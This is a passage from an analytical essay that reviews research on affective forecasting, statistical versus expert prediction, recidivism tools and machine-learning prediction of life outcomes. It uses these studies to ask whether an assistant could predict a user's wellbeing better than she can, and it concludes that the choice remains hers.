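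Participants rated their own happiness, and someone who has given up a job or a partner has a motive to believe that it was for the best. It is somewhat reassuring that friends rated people who had made an important change 1.4 points happier than those who hadn't, close to the 1.3-point gap in participants' own ratings. But friends may have heard the same flattering story from the participants, and there were too few friends to repeat the coin-toss analysis with their ratings.

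Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that bad forecasts kept people from making a change. Levitt asked people how likely they were to make the change, but he did not compare how happy they expected to be with how happy they became. Some may have stayed because they overestimated how much leaving would hurt, while others may have known that they would be happier if they left but stayed for the sake of their children or colleagues.

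### Which forecasts people rely on

Forecasts could be poor on the whole and still lead to good decisions if people relied on the accurate ones. Psychologists tested this with 178 medical students in California who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to train. The students said they had relied more on how intensely happy they expected a placement to make them than on how often or how long they expected to feel happy. They also forecast intensity most accurately. In the week after they learned their placements, their forecasts were off by an average of 0.9 points for intensity and 1.1 for frequency on a 9-point scale, and by 1.6 for duration on an 11-point scale. In further surveys about applying to college, voting and travelling during the pandemic, people again said they relied most on intensity.

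Students who had forecast the intensity of their happiness more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes three months after starting. This is weak evidence that good forecasts lead to good choices, because the accuracy of all their forecasts, together with how highly they had ranked the programme, accounted for only 8% of the variation in satisfaction, and students who had been worse at forecasting frequency were more satisfied. The researchers also relied on the students' accounts of how they had decided, and people have limited insight into how they make decisions.

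This study is also less reassuring because the students forecast how happy they would be about the news, when they were choosing where to spend the next three to seven years. Life satisfaction is more closely related to how often people feel happy than to how intensely. The students may have relied on their most accurate forecast when a less accurate one mattered more.

### Choosing less happiness on purpose

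So far Omar has wanted only to be as satisfied with his life as possible. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people choose the option they think would make them happier or more satisfied. The researchers asked 2,699 Americans about hypothetical choices, using patients in a Denver waiting room, Cornell students and a nationally representative telephone sample. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and 6 hours of sleep. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

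The two answers matched 83% of the time. When they differed, they tended to differ in the same direction. In the national sample, 7% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while only 1% did the reverse. Among the students, mismatches were much more common for some decisions than for others.

| Students' choice | Chose the option they expected to make them less happy |
|---|---|
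| An apple or an orange | 5% |
| Travelling home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 17% |
| Socialising or sleep and schoolwork | 23% |
| More sleep or more income | 24% |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 25% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 38% |

These figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way. The researchers included the fruit question as a check, since little except enjoyment is at stake. They based the questions about Thanksgiving, socialising, college and careers on decisions other students had listed as their most important. Mismatches averaged 26% across those four questions. Nearly all the career mismatches came from students who chose the practical career but thought they would be happier following their interest.

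To find out why, Benjamin and colleagues had students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of what they chose. But students also favoured options that offered more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status, even when they did not expect to be happier themselves. For the career question, expected happiness alone explained 24% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

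The size of the mismatch depends on how the researchers asked. Asking the same people what they would choose and what would make them happier seems to have led some to exaggerate the contrast. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average difference between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. But a single question can miss people who would give up happiness if the trade-off were different. Some of the Denver patients chose between leaving a legacy and earning more, at three levels of income. About 12% chose against their expected happiness at any given level, but 22% did so at at least one level.

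The choices were also hypothetical, but a later study found a similar pattern in a real decision. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after they had ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, these rankings matched the students' expected happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. Some students had put prestige or a spouse's preferred location first.

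The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that many such choices are mistakes, because people deciding between options give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things they can count, such as salary. Some of the 2012 results fit this view. In all seven scenarios with a trade-off between money and something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. But students also gave up happiness for a sense of purpose and a happy family, which are hard to count.

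Benjamin and colleagues asked the students whether any choices they had made against their own expected happiness were mistakes. Only 7% said yes, although 23% thought they would regret such a choice. Their answers can't rule out error, since they had not had to live with the results, but they make it hard to assume that someone who chooses less happiness must have misjudged what would make her happy.

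Part of the mismatch between people's choices and their expected happiness arises because happiness is too narrow a measure of what they want. In the Denver sample, people chose against their expected happiness 17% of the time but against their expected life satisfaction only 11% of the time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave a similar reason in 2018 for abandoning happiness research, saying that people "want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives". People also want things other than life satisfaction. UCLA Anderson Review describes surveys in which Benjamin and others had people choose between small improvements in pairs of goods from a list of 136. Participants gave high priority to health and cared about living morally, while feeling happy did not rank especially high.

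### Choices that change what a person values

Some choices also change what the chooser cares about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't make these choices rationally by the usual method of working out how good each outcome would be for them. She imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. His friends have all become vampires and tell him that it is wonderful, but that he can't understand it until he tries. He doesn't know what being a vampire is like, and his friends may enjoy it only because becoming vampires changed what they care about.

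Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. She argues that a woman can't know what being a parent would be like for her until she becomes one, so she can't judge beforehand how much she would value it. Paul adds that parenthood may also change the woman's deepest preferences. Suppose a woman who now values her independence above almost everything rates her life at 7. As a mother she would rate it at 8, partly because she would no longer mind having lost her independence. Even if she somehow knew this in advance, she would still have to decide whether to go by the values she has now or the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

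Other philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, have replied that a person can make a reasonable decision about an experience without knowing what it is like, as long as she has some idea of how likely she is to value it. Other people's experience provides evidence about that. If a woman now rates her life at 7, and 70% of women like her rate theirs at 8 after having a child while 30% rate theirs at 5, her expected rating after having a child is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1, slightly above her current one. Paul objects that a person who decides such an intimate matter from statistics is setting aside her own point of view where it should count most.

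The reply is convincing about ignorance, since people reasonably take jobs and undergo operations based on what happened to others, without being able to imagine the result. It is less convincing about changing values, because the figure of 7.1 depends entirely on ratings the women gave after they had changed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves, but someone still has to set the weights. Even a perfect forecast that a woman would be at 8 as a mother would therefore not prove that she was wrong to remain childless at 7.

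Levitt's experiment can't settle the matter either. In it, 415 people tossed a coin on whether to have a child, but the last survey came six months later, before anyone who conceived because of the toss would normally have given birth.

Two years in Singapore would probably change Mara less than having a child would. But if she came back more ambitious and less attached to her home town, her later ratings would partly reflect those new priorities, so the same difficulty would arise on a smaller scale.

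### How much of the gap is error

A choice that leaves someone less happy than the alternative would have is a forecasting error only if they wanted the happier option and misjudged which one it was. Even then, they may have judged well and been unlucky. For example, someone could pick the job that was more likely to suit them and end up with a terrible manager.

A sizeable part of the gap therefore doesn't come from this kind of error. In the 2012 study, people knowingly chose the option they expected to make them less happy about 17% of the time, and 26% of the time in the students' more important decisions. An assistant that treated every such choice as a misprediction would be wrong about these people, whatever they later reported. In the remaining cases, people chose the option they expected to make them happier, so ranking the options wrongly would have led them to the wrong choice.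 None of these studies measured how often that happens, and it can't be inferred from the size of people's forecasting errors.

Levitt's experiment provides the best evidence that some of the gap is real error, because he also asked people whether they had decided correctly. He scored their answers 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unsure. For important decisions, making a change because of the coin raised this score by 0.46 after two months. It also made people more likely to say they would have decided the same way with perfect foresight. Self-justification may have inflated these answers, but they suggest that many who stayed put were making a mistake by their own standards, not just by a researcher's measure of happiness.

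Across all the decisions in the two-month survey, people's happiness correlated only weakly (0.18) with whether they thought they had decided correctly. At two months, people who had made an important change were already more likely to approve of it, although Levitt could not yet detect any gain in their happiness. Mara might likewise report a 6 in Singapore, a point less than she would have reported at home, and still say that she was right to go.

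## Statistical rules compared with expert judgement

The case for overruling Mara also requires an algorithm that predicts her wellbeing better than she does. Psychologists were comparing formulas with human forecasters long before AI assistants existed, but the humans were mostly experts predicting other people's outcomes. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, defined how the two should be compared in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*.

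*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways of turning information about someone into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same result. To compare the two fairly, researchers apply both to the same facts about the same people and check the predictions against what happened. A formula can include human judgements, such as an interviewer's rating of how anxious a patient seemed, as long as they count the same way for every patient.

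Meehl found that formulas generally did better than experts in the studies available to him. The best-known later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, the two were similarly accurate. Formulas also outperformed experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

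An average gain of 10% is modest, and an expert often does as well as the formula. But the formula is rarely much worse than the expert, and it is usually cheaper.

### Why crude formulas do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that formulas often succeed with very crude weights instead of carefully calculated ones. The crudest sensible method is to put all the facts on a common scale and count them equally.

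Suppose a department is comparing two applicants. The first has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the second has 680 and 3.7. If applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 50, the first is 2 standard deviations above average and the second is 0.6 above. If grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first is 1 standard deviation below average and the second is 1 above. With equal weights, the first applicant's total is 2 − 1 = 1 and the second's is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The department should therefore prefer the second.

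Dawes compared this method with human judges and with formulas that used weights fitted to data. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome and judges | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients had a psychosis or a neurosis (clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
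| Illinois graduate students' first-year grades (fellow students at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (graduate students at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every case, and better than the fitted weights in every case except the diagnosis of patients. That study had 861 patients, enough to estimate the weights well. The Illinois study had only 90 students and ten facts about each, so the fitted weights partly reflected chance patterns in that sample. Equal weights avoid this problem because they are not fitted to a sample. Dawes thought researchers needed at least 15 to 20 cases for each fact before fitted weights were worth using.

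Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against a person. Across 10,000 such formulas, the average correlation with the Illinois students' grades was 0.51, well above the judges' 0.33. Something other than slightly wrong weights must have made the judges less accurate.

Inconsistency is one likely reason experts predict less accurately than statistical rules. A judge may rate the same file differently after lunch or after reading a brilliant application, whereas a formula gives the same answer each time. Researchers can build a formula that imitates a judge by estimating how much weight the judge gives each fact, and the imitation usually predicts better than the judge. For the Illinois judges, the correlation between predictions and outcomes rose from 0.33 to 0.50, although the formula used only the weights they seemed to apply themselves.

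People also find it hard to combine facts of different kinds. In a study that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

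A formula is also unaffected by information it doesn't include. An applicant's charm at interview can sway an admissions officer but doesn't change a total based on grades and test scores. This may be why interviews increased the experts' disadvantage in Grove and colleagues' analysis.

Some of the individual comparisons are weak. The Oregon committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The case for formulas depends on the same result recurring across many studies.

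### Broken legs and other exceptions

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to abandon a formula. If an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would conclude that he won't go. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included them.

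Experts tend to see too many cases as exceptions to the formula. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses ten of them. If she can't tell which predictions are wrong, she will on average spoil eight correct ones and fix two wrong ones, so the total falls to 74. To break even, half her reversals have to be of wrong predictions, although these make up only a fifth of all cases. A more accurate formula makes fewer mistakes, so she has to be better at spotting them.

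Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, cites research in which experts who adjusted statistical scores for an offender's risk of committing another crime often made the scores less accurate. Some experts were speculating. Others raised a score because of something it already included, such as a long criminal record, and so counted it twice. Slobogin adds that clinicians seldom follow up their predictions, so they rarely find out which of their adjustments were justified.

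Experts judge more accurately when they start from a good list of factors to consider. With some tools for assessing the risk of violence, the evaluator rates a fixed set of risk factors and then makes her own judgement of how dangerous the person is. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment...* describes a 2008 survey of 113 studies in which these judgements were about as accurate as purely statistical instruments. The list may provide much of the benefit of a formula because it keeps the evaluator from overlooking important factors.

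Doctors also predict how patients will fare about as well as formulas do. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a 2024 systematic review, covers 41 studies that compared the two directly. Most of the studies used a measure called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome received a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The median was 0.73 for the statistical models and 0.71 for the doctors. Doctors may come this close because they notice things at the bedside that the models have no data on. But 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so this finding is weaker evidence than Grove and colleagues' result.

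### The dispute over predicting reoffending

American courts use statistical tools to help decide whom to detain and for how long. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared one of the best known, a commercial product called COMPAS, with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, listing sex, age, current charge and previous offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

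Meehl's result looks much less general if untrained strangers can match a formula. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few highly predictive facts and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Almost half the defendants did reoffend, so people who guessed "yes" about half the time were close to the actual rate. Judges usually work from thick files, rarely hear what happened to the people they sentenced, and often have to predict much rarer crimes.

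Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, giving feedback to only some participants, chosen at random. Their results on the original cases were similar to Dressel and Farid's. People were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

Only 11% of the defendants were arrested for violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time when predicting whether a defendant would be arrested for such a crime, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Participants predicted far too many arrests even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these were. Much of this error was bias, and feedback removed most of that bias.

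Anyone who predicted that no defendant would be arrested for a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time, so that figure doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell defendants apart. A better test is whether a forecaster can rank people by risk. Lin and colleagues had participants judge a set of people on probation, 9% of whom later went back to prison. The participants received no feedback but saw fuller descriptions, including details such as employment and drug use. The half they rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with about 50% for a random half. The existing statistical tool put 74% of them in its riskier half, and a model that Lin and colleagues built put 80% there.

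The gap widened because the researchers' model made good use of the added details, while people did about as well with them as without them. Slobogin takes this as evidence that people do badly when they have to pick out what matters from noisy detail, but the experiment doesn't quite show that, because all the added details were relevant. Real case files also contain plenty of irrelevant detail, which may well make human predictions worse, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

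The two studies are compatible. Dressel and Farid gave their participants a few facts that mattered. Choosing those facts is the hard part, and once it is done, a formula can improve little on people's predictions. Dawes would have expected this, since he thought experts' real skill was knowing what to look at.

Newer work supports the formulas over unstructured judgement. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgements, that compared the two directly. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. Accuracy figures for any single tool still warrant some caution. Palo Alto University describes a 2013 analysis in which studies by a tool's designers reported about twice as much predictive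 validity as independent studies.

### What carries over to a person's own wellbeing

The experts who did worse than formulas in these comparisons were predicting other people's outcomes. An admissions officer reading a file has roughly the same facts as the formula and combines them less consistently. In Mill's terms, both rely on general presumptions, and the formula applies them better. Mara, however, knows things about her life that her assistant doesn't, and several of them might, like the broken leg, overturn a formula's prediction. Meehl's comparison holds the information equal, which is hardly possible when one of the forecasters is the person concerned. Mara could still predict less accurately than a formula, because she may be inconsistent or want the job too much to think clearly about it, but a formula's greater accuracy than a parole officer's is poor evidence that she would.

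The outcomes were also mostly grades, diagnoses and arrests, but Dawes reports one formula for something close to wellbeing, marital happiness. It subtracts the rate at which a couple argued from the rate at which they made love. In a study of 42 couples in Missouri, one partner in each couple kept a record of both. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, compared with only two of the 30 happily married couples. Two later studies found correlations of 0.40 and 0.81 between the formula and people's ratings of their marital happiness.

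Both of those studies had fewer than 30 participants, and the formula tracked how happy people were around the time they kept the records, so it hardly predicted their future happiness. It also wasn't compared with human judgement, and participants could hardly have done worse than the formula because their own ratings were the outcome. The formula was still useful to one participant, who decided to get a divorce after noticing from her records that she was fighting more than loving. She had supplied all the facts herself, and the records only helped her see the pattern.

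An assistant could do something similar for Mara. She could rate Singapore and home on the things she cares about, such as her work, friendships and marriage, and the assistant could add up the scores. This would follow Dawes's division of labour, in which people choose and judge the facts and a formula combines them. The studies above don't show that this method would improve decisions about wellbeing, but Mara would still make the decision herself.

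A formula can clearly outperform a human forecaster and still have little accuracy. Dawes quotes a dean who was unimpressed that a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with students' later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's: "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance, the square of 0.4, is better than explaining 4%. Both had a point. With the best possible correction for bias and scale, the formula's typical error would be about 8% smaller than the error from guessing the average for every student, and the committee's would be about 2% smaller. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the formula would pick the better of two randomly chosen students about 63% of the time, and the committee about 56%.

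Tools for predicting crime have similar limits. Slobogin reports that their AUCs are generally above 0.6 but very rarely above 0.75. Palo Alto University describes a 2012 meta-analysis of tools for predicting violent offending, which covered 24,827 people. Only 41% of those classed as high risk later offended violently. Of those classed as low risk, 91% did not, but a high figure is easier to achieve here because most people don't offend anyway.

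Dawes thought people expect too much of prediction because they want the future to be predictable. He found it remarkable that anyone could explain even 16% of the variance in how students in their twenties would turn out, because so much depends on later luck, such as whether they form a happy relationship or join a research group that falls apart. Mara's next two years depend on similar luck.

A department with ten places has to choose ten people, so it should use the more accurate method even if both are poor. Poor absolute accuracy would matter more for Mara, because an assistant doesn't have to choose for her at all.

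## How well algorithms predict what happens in a person's life

Most of the formulas that outperformed experts used only a few facts about each person. Mara's assistant has years of her messages and far more powerful software than Dawes had in 1979, but it won't necessarily predict much better than those formulas did. Extra information has improved predictions of individual lives less than one might expect. In the best-known test, researchers had thousands of facts about each family, and their best predictions were only somewhat more accurate than those of a model that used four.

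### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict life outcomes. The contest used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when each child was born and returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They asked about income, relationships, health and work, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and observed their homes. At age 9 they also interviewed the children and their teachers. The contest used 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected from birth to age 9.

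When the organisers planned the contest, they already had the age-15 data but had not released it to other researchers. They gave contestants every family's records up to age 9 and the age-15 outcomes for half the families, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the rest. The final scores came from families whose outcomes no contestant had seen.

The Challenge covered six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit (roughly, perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. Several of these matter to wellbeing, but none is a measure of happiness or life satisfaction, so the Challenge did not test how well algorithms predict wellbeing itself.

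Over five months in 2017, 160 teams, many using machine learning, submitted valid predictions. The best R² on held-out data was about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.05 means the typical error was only 2.5% smaller than the error from guessing the average for every family.

The organisers also built a benchmark model with four variables chosen by an expert on families. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best entries, which could draw on another 12,938 variables, were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many other entries were less accurate.

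The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. Most teams were wrong about the same families, and combining their entries brought no substantial improvement. Combining forecasts often helps because one forecaster's errors can cancel out another's, but this happens less when forecasters make the same errors.

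The low scores can't be blamed on one team's bad choices, because many teams took part and each could use any method. The scores could still be due to the data, which all the teams shared. The contest also didn't compare the algorithms' predictions with the families' own expectations. An R² of 0.05 is poor, but a parent asked six years earlier whether she would be evicted might have done no better.

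### Hundreds of other outcomes

Six outcomes are too few to show whether lives are hard to predict in general, since the organisers might have picked difficult ones by chance. In October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues published results for 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, so the typical error was about 1.5% smaller than from guessing the average. For 31% of the outcomes, the algorithms did no better than guessing the average.

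Cantrell and colleagues compared their algorithms with an even simpler benchmark than the Challenge's. For each outcome, a computer picked the single variable most closely related to it and predicted the outcome from that alone. Using the complex algorithms instead raised R² by a median of 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

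The full results include several questions about how people felt. The table compares them with school grades and two of the most predictable outcomes.

| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² of the complex procedure | R² of the one-variable benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child's school grades | 0.17 | 0.07 |
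| Caregiver's satisfaction with their own life | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Caregiver's report that the child is unhappy, sad or depressed | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Child's score on a depression scale | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Child's score on a happiness scale | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Child's answer to "I love life" | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Child's answer to "I feel happy" | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Of these outcomes, the caregiver's life satisfaction is closest to what Mara's assistant would have to forecast. At 0.15, it was much more predictable than the typical outcome, but a single variable accounted for most of that predictability, and the typical error was only about 8% smaller than the error from guessing the average. Nine years of records were almost no help in predicting how happy the children would be at 15.

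The children's results are probably a poor guide to how well an adult's future can be predicted. A lot changes between ages 9 and 15, and the earlier surveys often lacked the many questions that suit a teenager but make no sense for a young child. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. Mara's assistant also has to predict only two years ahead, and predictions probably become less accurate over longer periods.

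Accuracy also seems to depend on who reports the child's feelings. The algorithms predicted caregivers' reports that a child was unhappy better than they predicted the child's own answers to "I feel sad" (0.03) or "I feel depressed" (0.02). Caregivers had also answered the earlier surveys, so the algorithms may partly have been predicting how a particular caregiver tends to describe a child. If so, that is another reason for the OECD's rule against letting one member of a household report another's wellbeing.

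The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly, such as body size, marriage and income. Complex methods predicted height with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the benchmark, which used only the child's sex. But when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height at age 9 to the benchmark, it also reached 0.62. A forecast that things will stay much the same can be accurate but still not help someone decide whether to change them.

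Some features of the study may have lowered the scores. Cantrell and colleagues applied one automated procedure to every outcome, and a researcher who concentrated on life satisfaction might have found a better model. However, on the five outcomes that both projects covered, the procedure did about as well as the Challenge's winners. Answers to a single question are also noisy. Scales that combine several questions were somewhat more predictable, with a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Newer models that are first trained on many other datasets might also do better, but nobody has yet tried them on all these outcomes.

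In another way the test was too easy, because the algorithms learned from children of the same generation as those whose lives they predicted, with outcomes measured at the same time. An assistant advising Mara would have to learn from people who moved abroad some years ago, when rents, visas and job markets were different.

### Why the predictions fail

Lundberg and colleagues used their family interviews to find out where the errors came from. Irreducible error (the spread of outcomes among people with the same record) and learning error (the algorithm's distance from those people's true average) add up to the total:

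average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose three children have identical records but later earn grade averages of 2, 3 and 4. The best single prediction for all three is 3, which is off by 1 point for two of them, so the irreducible error is (1² + 0² + 1²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67. An algorithm that predicts 3.5 is half a point from the best prediction, which adds a learning error of 0.5² = 0.25 and brings the average squared error to about 0.92.

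Events that happen after the data end cause some of the irreducible error. A boy named Charles attended an online school and usually did well, working in the dining room where his parents could watch him. At 15, during the term in which the researchers measured his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. The best algorithm from the Challenge used data that ended when he was nine, so it could not have accounted for this change. It predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and he later got As.

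The algorithm may have been roughly right about what kind of student Charles was and wrong only about one bad term. Forecasts of life satisfaction have the same problem. If Mara answers a survey in the week her flat floods, she may report a 5 instead of her usual 7, and even an excellent forecast of her usual rating would look wrong.

Other errors come from facts that existed at the time but that the survey missed or recorded too crudely. It missed the help Lola got from her neighbour and grandparents. When a girl called Hennessey was asked at 9 how close she felt to her mother, she chose "not very close", the most distant of four options. In her interview she described a mother who ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically, and sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The algorithm treated her answer the same as that of any other child who chose that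 option. It predicted an average grade of 2.71, but she reported 1.25.

An assistant that had read Hennessey's messages might well have noticed how bad things were at home, so richer data could plausibly prevent some such errors. But the interviews did not reveal a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. The missing facts differed from family to family. One boy's landlord built him a gym in the basement because the boy loved fitness, and a wealthy family in a different state mentored another child.

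Because Lundberg and colleagues chose many children whose outcomes were badly predicted, these stories show how predictions go wrong, but not how much of the total error each cause accounts for. The researchers did not tell the lead interviewers the predicted or actual grades, which should have limited leading questions. But the families knew how things had turned out, and people can usually find a cause for something that has already happened. Lundberg and colleagues also describe Bella, a girl whose schoolwork collapsed after her father died. Other children lose a parent and stay in school, so even an algorithm given information about the death could not have predicted with certainty what would follow.

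Learning error arises mainly because there are too few similar people to learn from. Eleven yes-or-no questions allow 2,048 combinations of answers, about as many as the 2,121 families in the Challenge's training data. With thousands of questions, no two families have the same record, so an algorithm has to infer which differences matter. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

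Adding more facts about each person therefore reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error unless the number of people also grows. Mara's assistant has many details about her, which helps reduce irreducible error. To learn what those details imply for her future, it would also need similar details about many other people, along with their later ratings of their lives. A company with millions of users might have their messages, but it would still have to ask them repeatedly, over years, how satisfied they were with their lives.

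### Larger datasets and language models

In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* (2020), the sociologist Filiz Garip argued that the Challenge's data might have been too limited to show what machine learning can do. She noted that every method was accurate for most families and consistently wrong about the same minority. She took this as a hint that the surveys were missing something essential about some families, which better data might supply.

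A less hopeful explanation for that pattern is that cautious models predict something near the average for everyone, so they are right about ordinary families and wrong about unusual ones, whatever the cause. Salganik and colleagues found that the hardest families to predict tended to be those furthest from the average, such as those with children who got unusually high or low grades. Few families were evicted, and the models made small errors for families who kept their homes and large errors for those who lost them, the cases that matter most for protecting people from bad outcomes.

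Garip's point about the amount of data is stronger. A few thousand families is a small sample for modern machine learning, and government registers in some countries cover the whole population. According to Cantrell and colleagues, larger samples can make predictions more accurate, though each increase helps less than the last. But registers leave out things that surveys ask about. In a Dutch contest to predict births, predictions based on a small survey were more accurate than those based on the registers, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

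The best-known attempt to use registers is life2vec, which Germans Savcisens and colleagues published in 2024. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, but it learned from sequences of events in the lives of about six million Danes instead of from sentences. The order and timing of these events helped it predict whether someone would die, among other outcomes. Death is relatively easy to predict from registers because it depends heavily on age and illness, which officials and hospitals record, whereas life satisfaction depends more on things that registers don't contain.

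Few countries have registers like Denmark's, and surveys that ask about feelings rarely cover more than tens of thousands of people. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for the limited data by starting with a language model that had already learned from ordinary text how jobs, qualifications and illnesses relate to one another. They wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey as lists of events, such as finishing an apprenticeship at 19 or marrying at 26, and trained the model to continue these lists.

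In the main test, LifeSentence used data on a person's life up to a random point to predict what would happen next and at what age. Liu and colleagues compared it with five other algorithms trained on the same survey. The table includes the strongest of these, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the simplest, logistic regression.

| Model | Correct event | Correct event and age | Average error in age when the event was correct |
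|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than XGBoost at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting when. It got both right about 2.4 times as often as XGBoost, less than the threefold improvement reported in the paper's abstract. When death was the next event, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for XGBoost. When it missed a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead.

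These results give more reason for optimism than anything in the Challenge, although the scores aren't comparable because one is a percentage of correct answers and the other is an R². Some of the success comes from events that follow a fixed schedule. The next event after starting military service is almost always finishing it, and students tend to leave school at a predictable age. LifeSentence was less accurate for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together. Its share of fully correct predictions fell to roughly a quarter at its lowest, while the other algorithms fell below 10%.

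Marriage and divorce seem to be harder to predict. In another test, Liu and colleagues added an event that didn't belong to the record of a person's life and tested whether the model could identify it. The model succeeded 93.9% of the time, but it did worst on relationship events, because they can happen at almost any point in a life. Relationship decisions are among those for which people might most want a good forecast.

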